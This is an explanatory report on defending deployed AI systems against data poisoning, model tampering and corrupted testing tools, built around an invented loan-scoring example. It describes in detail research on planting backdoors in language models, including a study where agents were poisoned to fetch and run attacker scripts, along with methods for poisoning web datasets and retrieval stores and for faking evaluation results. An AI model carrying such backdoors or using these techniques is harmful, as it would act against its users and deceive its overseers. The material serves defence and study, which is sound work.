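# Security of deployed AI systems against data poisoning, model tampering and compromised testing and explanation tools

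## The parts of a deployed AI system and who can change them

An organisation that buys an AI system gets a trained model, the software that runs it, documents the model can consult, and usually tools that test the model and explain its answers. Most of these parts keep changing after the sale, and anyone who can change one of them can change what the system does or what its owner believes about it.

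Data poisoning means adding or changing data so that a model trained on it, or a system that looks things up in it, behaves as the attacker wants. Model tampering means changing or replacing the model, or the files and code that load it, without authorization. An attacker can also corrupt the testing and explanation tools so that a bad model looks sound. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning from ordinary attacks on the underlying computers, and its taxonomy covers only the first kind. A deployed system faces both, often in sequence. For example, an attacker might use a stolen password to reach the training data and then poison it.

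The discussion below uses an invented example. A lender buys a loan-scoring model from a vendor, the organisation that supplies and updates the system. The model comes with an explanation tool, which lists the reasons behind each score, and an assistant built on a language model, which answers questions from the lender's staff. The lender makes 10,000 loan decisions a day and is one of the vendor's 40 customers, all of which use the same model. The vendor retrains the model every month, so a flaw in one update can affect about 300,000 of this lender's decisions before the next update, and perhaps 12 million across all 40 customers if they are of similar size.

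Real systems are arranged in much the same way. Upstart, a US company, describes a lending marketplace in which more than 100 banks and credit unions use its models. It reports that about 124,800 new repayments fall due each business day across those partners and that the models respond to repayment data daily. It also reports that more than 91% of loans in the first quarter of 2026 went through with no human involvement on the company's side.

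### One decision, from training data to test report

Suppose an applicant asks the lender for $12,000. Her score depends on records of past loans, which show who borrowed, what they earned and whether they repaid. In training, the vendor's software adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, until the predictions match the recorded outcomes reasonably well. If most borrowers with two missed payments defaulted, the weights come to lower the score of anyone with two missed payments. Nobody writes that rule down, and in a large model it is hard to work out from the weights.

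Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of data. To make the assistant, the vendor took a general language model that another company had trained on web text and fine-tuned it on a few thousand questions and answers about lending.

The weights are stored in a file. To score the application, loading code reads that file into memory and passes the applicant's details through the model. Some file formats let a model file contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance released with seven agencies from other countries, warns that malicious files of this type keep appearing on popular sharing platforms, undetected by the platforms' security checks. The model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a language model processes, as well as configuration files and the code that runs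 the model. *Development-time threats*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, includes all of these in what a customer has to check, because a change to any one of them can alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

The applicant's score falls below the lender's threshold and the system declines the loan. The explanation tool reports the inputs that lowered the score most, in her case a short credit history and high existing debt. A loan officer asks the assistant whether an exception applies. The assistant searches a retrieval store, here a collection of the lender's policy documents, and the language model composes an answer from the passages it finds. The vendor never trained the assistant on those documents, but they influence its answers, so OWASP recommends the same protection for a retrieval store as for training data. A false sentence in a policy document can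 affect the assistant's answers the same afternoon. NIST traces a further weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through one channel, so a document can contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

Before each monthly release, the vendor tests the new model on loans whose outcomes it already knows. It uses an evaluation harness, which is software that runs a model on test tasks and computes its scores. The vendor then sends the lender a test report with a few pages of figures, and the lender's risk committee approves the update based on that report.

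| Part | Who changes it in ordinary work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor, from all 40 customers' repayment records and from datasets it buys | Daily |
| Weights | The vendor | Monthly |
| Loading code, tokenizer, configuration | The vendor and the authors of outside software libraries | With each software update |
| Assistant's standing instructions | The vendor | At any time |
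| Retrieval store | The lender's own staff | Whenever someone adds or edits a document |
| Explanation tool | The vendor and the authors of outside libraries | With each software update |
| Test data and evaluation harness | The vendor | Irregularly |

### Why release does not end the exposure

Only one row of that table depends on the lender's own staff, and the parts in every row change over time. The July model learns from repayments received in June, including those on loans that the June model approved. Staff add documents to the retrieval store. The vendor may replace the assistant's language model with a newer one. A new version of the explanation tool can change the reasons applicants receive even if the loan model stays the same.

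Each change also makes earlier checks out of date. A clean test result from May is little evidence about weights that were updated in June, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to verify and test every new version before they approve it. A lender that examines the system thoroughly at purchase and then accepts automatic monthly updates for a year will have run twelve models it never examined.

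The updates travel through continuous integration, a term with two meanings. In software engineering it means automatically building and testing each code change. When a programmer at the vendor alters the line that rounds incomes, a server rebuilds the scoring software and runs the tests within minutes. This practice can improve security, since the vendor can add security tests to the automatic run. In this report the term mostly refers more broadly to the standing automated connections through which updates, data and credentials pass between vendor and customer. The lender's computers upload the day's repayments every night and download new weights once a month, using a stored password and without anyone starting the transfer. An attacker on one side can use such a connection to reach the other.

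### Backdoors, counts and signatures

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A loan model with a backdoor might score everyone correctly except applicants who enter one rare job title, whom it always approves. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors, considered a user who outsources the training of a neural network. The outside party poisons the training set with examples that contain the trigger and returns a model with the backdoor.

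NIST points out that an attacker who uses poisoned data needs to control some of the training data and, later, the input where the trigger is placed. Controlling the input may be hard if it comes from a camera in a locked building, but it is no obstacle when the target is a lender, because anybody can fill in an application.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 200 applicants whom a model without the backdoor would decline add the trigger to their forms, and the backdoored model approves 180, the rate is 90%. The backdoor barely affects ordinary accuracy figures when few inputs carry the trigger. If 5 of the lender's 10,000 daily applications carry it, the backdoor can change that day's accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is well within normal variation.

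Describing the amount of poisoned data takes two numbers, the absolute count and the poisoning rate, which is poisoned data as a share of all training data. If the vendor trains on 2 million loan records, including 200 false ones that an attacker inserted, the count is 200 and the rate is 0.01%. If the vendor then doubles its dataset with clean records, the rate halves but the count doesn't change. Experiments have to determine which number governs the attack's success, and therefore whether the added records make the model safer.

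Cryptography provides the basic tools for detecting changes to files. A cryptographic hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and altering a single weight in the file produces a different string. The vendor publishes the hash of the June weights, the lender computes the hash of the file it received, and a mismatch means the file has changed. But an intruder who can replace the file on the vendor's download page can probably replace the published hash too. A digital signature protects against this. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and the lender checks the signature with a matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a signature that passes.

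Neither instrument covers what happened before the vendor signed the model. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that a hash or signature can verify that data matches what the source published, but not whether it was changed before publication. The same is true of model weights. If poisoned records put a backdoor in the June model, the backdoor works even though the signature is valid.

### Five positions for an attacker

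NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker controls: training data, the model's parameters, source code, outside resources that the model reads while running, or only the ability to send queries. Grouping these capabilities by who would hold them gives five positions.

A member of the public who publishes data has the least control over the system, because they can only hope that a vendor's collection software picks up their web pages or files. In the example, this threatens the assistant much more than the loan model. The assistant's underlying language model learned from web text, whereas the loan model learns from repayment records, which outsiders can influence only by borrowing.

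An attacker who steals a login at one of the other 39 lenders gains more access. He can file false repayment records, which enter the shared training data and affect the next monthly model that every customer receives. He can also plant documents in the retrieval store of the lender whose login he stole, but he cannot edit the weights directly.

The vendor also has its own suppliers, who provide datasets, the original language model and many software libraries. Someone who compromises a supplier gains access to whatever that supplier's component can access. Outside software often runs in the same environment as the training, and OWASP warns that a malicious component there could reach the training data or the model's parameters. The Australian Signals Directorate cites a 2024 case in which people who installed a compromised AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with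 it. An attacker who gained similar access at a vendor could use it to alter a model.

An intruder or insider at the vendor can reach nearly every part of the system. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a malicious insider who exploits loose storage permissions or poor signing to alter stored weights, compromising many downstream applications without detection. In two public cases, insiders or unknown persons interfered with AI systems, though neither case involved altered weights in a product that customers were using. The account of the first comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. ByteDance said that its commercial models were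 unaffected and that reports of the damage contained exaggerations. It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he tampered with the project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy about how resources were allocated, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

The other case involved Grok, a chatbot already in public use. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised modification. The change was to the chatbot's prompt, its standing instructions, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Checking the model's weights would not have detected it. xAI had a review process for such changes, but the company admitted that whoever made this one had bypassed it, according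 to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

Finally, the vendor may want to mislead its customer. It holds the signing key, writes the test report and supplies the explanation tool, so checks that might catch an intruder are of little use against the vendor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that outsources its loan classifier to a dishonest provider. The bank tests the classifier on data it has held back and finds it as accurate as the provider promised. But the provider also sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few insignificant digits of the requested amount so that the classifier always approves them.

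The story is a thought experiment, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be planted in any classifier. The backdoor has a secret key, much like a digital signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone without the key who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers give different answers. For two simpler kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, they prove that even a customer who has the complete weights and the training data cannot tell the difference. They leave open whether this stronger result extends to other popular training methods. One remedy they discuss is for the provider to prove that it ran an agreed training procedure honestly. This takes considerably more computation than the training alone, and it suits a customer who knows what procedure to ask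 for, whereas the lender in the example hired the vendor because it lacks that knowledge.

### Testing and explanation tools as evidence

The lender cannot judge a model by looking at its weights, so its confidence in the data, the weights and the vendor's updates rests largely on test results and explanations. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both for security. Performance tests can reveal poisoning through deviations from expected behaviour, but the Directorate notes that this comparison is invalid if someone has also poisoned the reference data. Better explanations make a poisoned model easier to spot.

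Suppose an intruder at the vendor poisons the loan model so that it approves bad loans from one broker. A test set with enough of that broker's past loans would expose the problem. If the intruder also deletes those loans from the test set, the test report shows no problem, and the risk committee follows its procedure and approves the update. The Coalition for Secure AI lists this danger as "Compromised Evaluation", in which fraudulent results help get a malicious model deployed, and it treats every component of the evaluation process as a possible target. An explanation tool can similarly mislead the lender by reporting high debt as the reason for a refusal when the model reacted to the applicant's postcode.

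A compromised tool also calls earlier models into question. A lender that discovers one bad model can return to last month's version, but if it discovers that its evaluation harness has given false results since January, it no longer has grounds to trust any version since then, including last month's.

How far test results can be trusted also depends on who runs the tools. Upstart gives each of its lenders fairness test results every quarter as part of its service, which a buyer without a testing team may find convenient. Such results are useful for guarding against data poisoning by an outsider, but less so against an insider with access to the test system. If the vendor is dishonest, the results are no more reliable than its own assurances.

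## How poisoned data reaches a system already in use

After the purchase, data keeps entering the lender's system by four routes. The company behind the assistant's language model collects web pages for its next version. The vendor buys or downloads datasets and also retrains the loan model on records that the 40 lenders send back. The lender's own staff add documents to the retrieval store. A document planted in that store can change an answer within minutes, while an attacker who publishes a web page may wait a year for a result, if one ever comes.

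### Web pages collected for the next model

Anyone can put up a web page, so the main obstacle to this kind of poisoning used to seem to be that an attacker couldn't know which pages a developer would collect, or when. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways around this.

Carlini and colleagues call their first method split-view poisoning because the people who compile a large image collection and those who later use it see different things at the same web address. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses and captions for about 400 million images. Everyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the compilers looked at them. In the meantime, some website owners stop paying for their domain names. Anyone can then take over those domains and put new pictures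 at the old addresses, under the old captions.

An attacker could cheaply take control of images in a web-scale dataset by buying the lapsed domains that had hosted them. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, and the same share of COYO-700M. Collecting COYO-700M had taken nearly a year, so on the day of its release about 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, answered every image request with an error message and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen target image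 as intended in 60% of attempts.

The second method, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, applies to sites that periodically publish copies of their content. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies made on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying software goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given page. A false sentence added just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer deletes it from the live page five minutes later. From 18 months of editing history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits to test this, and they expect that account bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well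 below these percentages.

Six of the datasets now come with a hash of each picture, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. But three later collections, including Falcon RefinedWeb, were released without hashes even though the attack was already public. Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who required a match would therefore discard about 60% of the pictures still online.

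For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, or holding each copy back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. In May 2025, however, the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies still described the copies as appearing twice a month at known times (*AI Data Security*).

Neither repair helps with an ordinary web crawl, because no trusted original exists. The NSA guidance suggests accepting a captioned image only if it appears on many separate sites, and advises organisations that lack the resources for such checks not to use crawled data.

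A poisoned page published today can't affect the lender until another company trains the assistant's next language model on it and the vendor adopts that model. The attacker can't speed up either step, but he may not need many pages. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models of several sizes with about 250 documents.

### Datasets bought or downloaded

Suppose the vendor buys a table of typical incomes by occupation and district and uses it to check what applicants claim to earn. The seller's employees, the seller's own sources and whoever runs the server that hosts the table can all change it. A false entry affects every model trained from the next monthly retraining onward, until somebody removes it.

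Besides checking the seller's hash or signature, the buyer can examine the data itself. In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate added advice to hold outside data on isolated machines and scan it automatically for poisoning and other malicious content before moving it to internal systems. Under the NSA guidance, the buyer then signs the data on arrival, stores every later change as a new entry, and checks the database before each training run. If that check fails, the buyer stops the training and audits the whole database.

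These measures can protect data once it arrives, but the buyer depends on the seller for what happened to it before then. The NSA guidance suggests requiring a formal certificate that the data contains no *known* compromised material. This gives limited assurance, because a seller who never noticed the poison can honestly sign it. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), from a US think tank, puts more weight on the supplier, under the motto "Know Your Supplier". A buyer of the income table would ask how the seller gathers its figures and who can edit them, which may reveal more than scanning the file.

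### Records, corrections and ratings sent back for retraining

Each of the 40 lenders sends the vendor 5,000 loan records a month, 200,000 in all. Suppose an attacker takes over the account that one lender uses to file and amend its records, and changes 200 defaulted loans to "repaid". All 200 loans came through one broker, and the attacker wants the model to approve that broker's future applicants. If 5% of loans normally default, the month's figures are as follows.

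| | All 40 lenders | The compromised lender |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Altered records | 200 (0.1%) | 200 (4%) |
| Defaults before the change | 10,000 (5%) | 250 (5%) |
| Defaults after the change | 9,800 (4.9%) | 50 (1%) |
| Typical random variation in defaults | about 100 | about 15 |

The last row gives the standard deviation, √(n × 0.05 × 0.95) for n records, which shows how much the count tends to vary by chance if loans default independently. For the whole batch, 200 missing defaults are about two standard deviations, and a change in interest rates could easily hide them. For the one lender, they are 13 standard deviations. A vendor that checks only the total will probably accept the batch, while one that also checks each contributor will see that one lender's default rate has fallen by four fifths in a month.

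An attacker who expects this check can work more slowly. If he alters 20 records a month, the change hardly exceeds the lender's random monthly variation, but after ten months he has still placed 200 false records. The NSA guidance's rule of thumb also favours him, because it treats abrupt changes as a likely attack and gradual ones as more likely drift, the ordinary change of data over time. Adding up the months helps, because over ten months the lender sends 50,000 records and the number of defaults varies by chance by only about 50, so 200 missing defaults stand out again.

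The attacker can also keep the default rate constant by changing 100 defaults to repayments and 100 repayments to defaults. Checking the rate for the lender or for the batch will not reveal this. Comparing rates by broker might, because the false records are concentrated at particular brokers. A better safeguard is for the vendor to return a monthly summary of the records it received, which the lender can compare with its own ledger. The attacker cannot change that ledger from the stolen account. The comparison should include corrections to old records, because checks designed for new loans could miss a change to last year's.

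Checks on each contributor's data also raise false alarms. A lender that stops serving risky borrowers will see its default rate fall for honest reasons, so an alarm has to lead to a phone call to the lender rather than automatic deletion of its data.

Ratings are harder to defend than loan records. Suppose the lender's staff mark the assistant's answers as helpful or unhelpful and the vendor fine-tunes on those marks. A rating is an opinion, so it can't be checked against a ledger the way a loan record can. There are probably also fewer ratings than loan records, so the same number of false entries would make up a larger share. If all 40 lenders together send 2,000 ratings a month, 200 false ones are 10% of the total. The NSA guidance calls for holding user feedback to the same security standards as training data, and for testing the model again each time feedback is added.

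### Documents in a retrieval store

The assistant's search software compares each question with every passage in the store and gives the language model the few that match best. The model can use these passages without being trained on them, so a false text takes effect as soon as the software has indexed it. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the text can keep affecting answers across questions and sessions.

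The attack works only if the search selects the planted passage and the model then relies on it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) traces this two-part design to an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG, which reached high success rates with five planted passages for each target question. An attacker who knows nothing about the search software can still get a passage selected by writing text that closely resembles the question he expects. The poisoned text can be a tiny share of the store. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which follows the PoisonedRAG set-up, uses stores of about 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, and five passages make up 0.0002% of the smaller one.

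*Vis-Poison* (2026) tested images with small malicious edits in stores of 30,000 items. Searches returned the edited images in 57% to 88% of attempts, depending on the collection and the software. The whole attack, including the false answer, succeeded less often, in roughly 40% to 65% of attempts across six language models. *RAG Safety* (2025) describes a similar gap in systems that search a network of linked facts. Searches readily returned planted facts, but the language models often rejected them. When a model did accept a planted fact, that fact tended to dominate the answer.

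Attacks with planted text have produced higher figures. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) reports success near 100% with seven language models on one set of questions. In that study the attacker also altered users' questions on their way to the system, which at the lender would require control of the software between the loan officer and the assistant. Altering the questions seems to have added little. *PIDP-Attack* calls the set "highly saturated", which implies that PoisonedRAG, with planted passages alone, already came close to the maximum.

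It is unclear how much protection a larger store gives. The thesis on construction regulations cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. This seems inconsistent with the high success rates in stores of millions. Perhaps the total size matters less than the number of genuine passages that answer the same question. If so, the lender's assistant would be safer on everyday topics, which dozens of its documents cover, than on a rare exception that appears in only one.

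The attacker's main obstacle is getting permission to write to the store. At the lender, only a small group of staff should have that permission, and a second person should approve each change to a policy document. This protection disappears if the assistant also searches emails or uploaded application files, since any applicant can then add text to the store. Recovery is easier than with a poisoned model, because deleting the poisoned document immediately removes its influence on new answers. But the lender still has to find the document and review the decisions its staff made while it was in the store.

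### Poisoning outside the laboratory

All the attack figures above come from experiments or estimates. Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, where about 183 million pictures had changed since release, they inspected a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious, though a sample of that size could miss a small attack. Vandals do edit Wikipedia, and criminals routinely buy lapsed domains to spread malware, but the search found no one using these methods to influence a model.

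In October 2025, the first edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) stated that joint reporting had "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". It added that, according to other research, around 25% of organisations had been victims.

The joint reporting is almost certainly the NSA guidance of May 2025, which has the same title and was co-written by the Directorate. The guidance states that malicious actors "employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process", but only as part of a general description of the threat. Its chapters on the data supply chain and maliciously modified data name no victim or incident. For web-scale datasets, the guidance relies on the 2023 demonstrations and calls the two techniques "viable threats". The agencies may know of cases that they cannot publish, but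 the published evidence is too weak to justify the word "confirmed".

The 25% probably comes from a survey for IO, a company that sells compliance software. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) gives 26%, which Infosecurity Magazine rounded in its headline, *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. The timing also fits, because *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning attacks* (Mitchell, 2025) covered the survey on 23 September, about three weeks before the Australian guidance appeared.

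A polling firm asked 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, which types of incident their business had experienced in the past 12 months, and 26% chose data poisoning. IO describes these as organisations whose training data hackers had corrupted. But in describing the method and the incidents, Muncaster neither defines poisoning nor mentions any check on the answers. Some respondents may have had in mind a manipulated chatbot or simply bad data. Other respondents' organisations may have been poisoned without anyone noticing, since a backdoor is hard to see. In the same survey, 71% reported a fine for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules within the year, which seems far too high and casts doubt on the other answers. The 26% is therefore only the share of respondents who chose that answer, and is very weak evidence of how many organisations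 attackers have poisoned.

The Directorate dropped the percentage in its March 2026 revision, which refers only to "several organisations". Its list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), does not mention this. The revision also replaced other survey percentages with words, so the change may have been stylistic rather than a retraction. The sentence about adversaries already poisoning training data did not change.

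## What poisoned data does to a model and how much is needed

There is little published evidence of real poisoning attacks, but researchers have deliberately poisoned many models to study the effects. Their experiments show that a few hundred bad documents can plant a backdoor in a model trained on millions of good ones. They also show how much of the backdoor remains after further training on clean data.

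### How training forms a backdoor

Suppose an attacker gets 200 false records into the 2 million that the vendor uses to train the loan model. Each describes a borrower with poor credit and the same rare job title, and labels the loan as repaid. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. At first the model predicts default for all 200 borrowers, which counts as 200 errors. These errors disappear once the weights link the job title to repayment. Hardly anyone else in the data has that title, so the link does no harm to the other 1,999,800 predictions and training does not weaken it.

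A very simple scoring model makes this exact. Let *t* be 1 if an applicant has the rare title and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be the weight that multiplies *t*. The model turns the weighted sum of all its inputs into a probability of repayment, *p*. The recorded outcome *y* is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. In logistic regression, the standard model of this kind, each record changes *v* by

*η* × (*y* − *p*) × *t*

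where *η* is a small step size. A record without the title has *t* = 0 and leaves *v* alone. Each false record has *t* = 1 and *y* = 1, so it raises *v* until *p* is close to 1. If the vendor adds 18 million clean records, the 200 false ones still push *v* about as far in one pass through the data. Honest borrowers with the same title would interfere, because one who defaulted has *t* = 1 and *y* = 0 and pushes *v* back down. An attacker would therefore choose a title that almost no real applicant has.

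In a neural network, no single weight is dedicated to the trigger, so clean examples can disturb what the model learned from poisoned ones. Language models still learn backdoors in the same general way. They train by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. If an odd phrase always comes before gibberish in the training text, a model learns to produce gibberish after that phrase because this improves its predictions.

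To tell whether a model has learned a backdoor, researchers need to measure its attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and run the same test on inputs without it, because a model that gave the attacker's chosen output for every input would also score 100%. They can measure the poisoning rate as a share of documents or of tokens, and the two rates differ if the poisoned documents are unusually long or short.

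### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on models trained on web data usually set the amount of poisoned data as a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could place. In October 2025, a study by Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

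Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At every size, some models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, so among these the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the clean text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

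The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour that the researchers could measure without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when 250 documents were poisoned, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

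The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was still no harder to poison, and according to Anthropic, the smallest showed the weakest effect with this number of documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

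For a German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted a formula to the results, with *k* poisoned examples among *n* in total:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

Under this formula, raising *n* a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, increases the *k* needed for any given success rate by only about five. The formula is a better guide to how *k* grows with *n* than to the absolute value of *k*. It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the training runs needed between 50 and 90. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

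The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers cut the step size to a sixteenth. The figure of 250 comes from one set-up, and a different one could need more or fewer.

If the loan model behaves like these language models, the vendor gains little protection from doubling its clean data. None of the experiments used a loan-scoring model, though. Souly and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic adds that earlier researchers found it harder to poison a model into writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules than into producing gibberish. It also points out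 that an attacker's main difficulty is getting anything into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. Their models were agents, which are language models that act through other software, in this case by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoored agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, a single memorised command lets him do almost anything the agent is permitted to do.

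Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. All later training was clean. They first fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 examples of commands, conversations and safe answers. They then used preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for completing command-line tasks.

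One trigger tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. Another was ordinary text, in the form of file paths containing a particular company's name. Such paths can appear in a user's own request without the attacker's help.

They ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-attempt figures are a better measure of the risk to one user who asks once.

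| Parameters | Ordinary text: at least once in 32 | Ordinary text: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor works unevenly across prompts. At 4 billion parameters, 1.8% of attempts with the rare string succeed. If every attempt had that same chance, at least one of 32 would succeed on 1 − 0.982³² = 44% of prompts. The measured figure is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts, where roughly one attempt in six works.

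The figures are averages over three training runs, whose results varied widely. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably overstates how much the choice of trigger matters, because the test tasks also differed. Prompts with the ordinary-text trigger asked the agent to set up machines, where downloading and running a script is normal. Prompts with the rare-string trigger asked for tasks such as file and log operations, and Hu and colleagues had removed download and installation requests from that set. Models trained without poison never produced the malicious command, so the poison was the cause. But the tests of poisoned models without a trigger also used general command-line tasks, so they do not show how often a poisoned agent would run the command on a set-up request containing another company's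 path.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in the style of technical documentation. With the ordinary-text trigger at 4 billion parameters, the factual style reached 92.7% and the imitated conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that factual documents give the model a belief it can apply in any format, including formats introduced in later training. This makes filtering the data harder, since the more effective poison also looks more like normal text. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean one.

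### Why 100 million tokens does not contradict 250 documents

In a training set of 100 billion tokens, a rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250-document attack. Hu and colleagues also tested lower rates with the rare string and the largest model, down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. At that lowest rate, the model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. They ran five further experiments with only 250 documents, across different model sizes and both triggers, and the attack never succeeded.

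In the 250-document study, Souly and colleagues claim that the number of documents needed for a given behaviour barely grows with the training set, not that 250 are enough for every behaviour. Their backdoor only had to produce gibberish, and any random tokens count as that, whereas the agent has to reproduce one exact command in a suitable situation. They also tested their backdoor straight after the poisoned training, while the agents went through three stages of clean training before the final test.

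The agent study says little about whether count or share governs its own backdoor. Three runs each used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, with larger models training on more text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Success at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

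Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains a rise followed by a fall. The 20.8% is higher than the 9.4% that the same size of model reached in the best of three runs with the full 0.1%. Each row is a single run, so chance may account for much of the pattern. For the ordinary-text trigger at 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues report 92.7% with 100 million tokens and zero with 250 documents, but nothing in between. An attacker might need most of the 100 million tokens or only a small part of them.

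### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Clean training did not remove the backdoor from Hu and colleagues' agents, and its first stage made the backdoor more effective. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 30.2% after the poisoned training, when the model had not yet learned to respond to requests. The rate rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning taught the model to respond, and preference training and reinforcement learning then hardly changed it.

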